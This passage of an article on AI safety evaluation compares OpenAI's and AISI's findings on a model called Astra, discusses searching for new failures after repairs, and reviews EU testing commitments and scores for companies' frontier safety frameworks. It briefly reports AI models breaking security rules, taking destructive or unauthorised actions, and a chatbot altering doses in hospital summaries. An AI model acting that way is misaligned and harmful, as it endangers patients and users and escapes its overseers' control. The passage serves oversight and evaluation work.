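By contrast, OpenAI's own alignment tests found that, overall, Astra tended to break security and safety rules less than GPT-5.6 Sol did. OpenAI also found it significantly less likely to take destructive or unauthorised actions in realistic browsing and office work. Both organisations could be right, because a model can break fewer rules in general and still be more inclined, or more able, to carry out one particular attack. A company deciding whether to let Astra handle office work would care more about OpenAI's result, and one deciding whether to let it test network security without safeguards would care more about AISI's.

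The September test may have turned the July discovery into a measurement. AISI calls "information from prior incidents" a valuable tool, but it is referring to incidents in general, and Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed others that summer. AISI says a full assessment also requires spotting failures that no earlier model has shown, which it calls an urgent and open technical question.

### Who has to keep searching?

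After a successful repair, the tester has to search again, because retraining may have introduced new failures and a fixed test will only detect the old one. Companies have a commercial reason to measure a failure that customers have complained about, but less reason to pay for a search that may find nothing, or may find a failure that delays a release.

Companies that sign the safety chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) agree to include open-ended testing in their evaluations of the most capable models, to find unexpected behaviours, the limits of a model's abilities, and emergent properties. This testing is meant to help them understand systemic risks, which are large-scale risks such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control. A chatbot that alters doses in one hospital's summaries might not count as a systemic risk.

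In late 2025, companies promised little of this in their safety frameworks, which are their policies for managing catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. The median score for identifying risks of all kinds was 16%, and a company that matched its best peer on every criterion would have scored 47%. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, because their frameworks concentrated on categories chosen in advance, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

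These scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more than it has promised. Anthropic, for example, has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. But outsiders can't hold a company to a search it never promised. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened even their written commitments when they revised their frameworks, without clearly explaining why.
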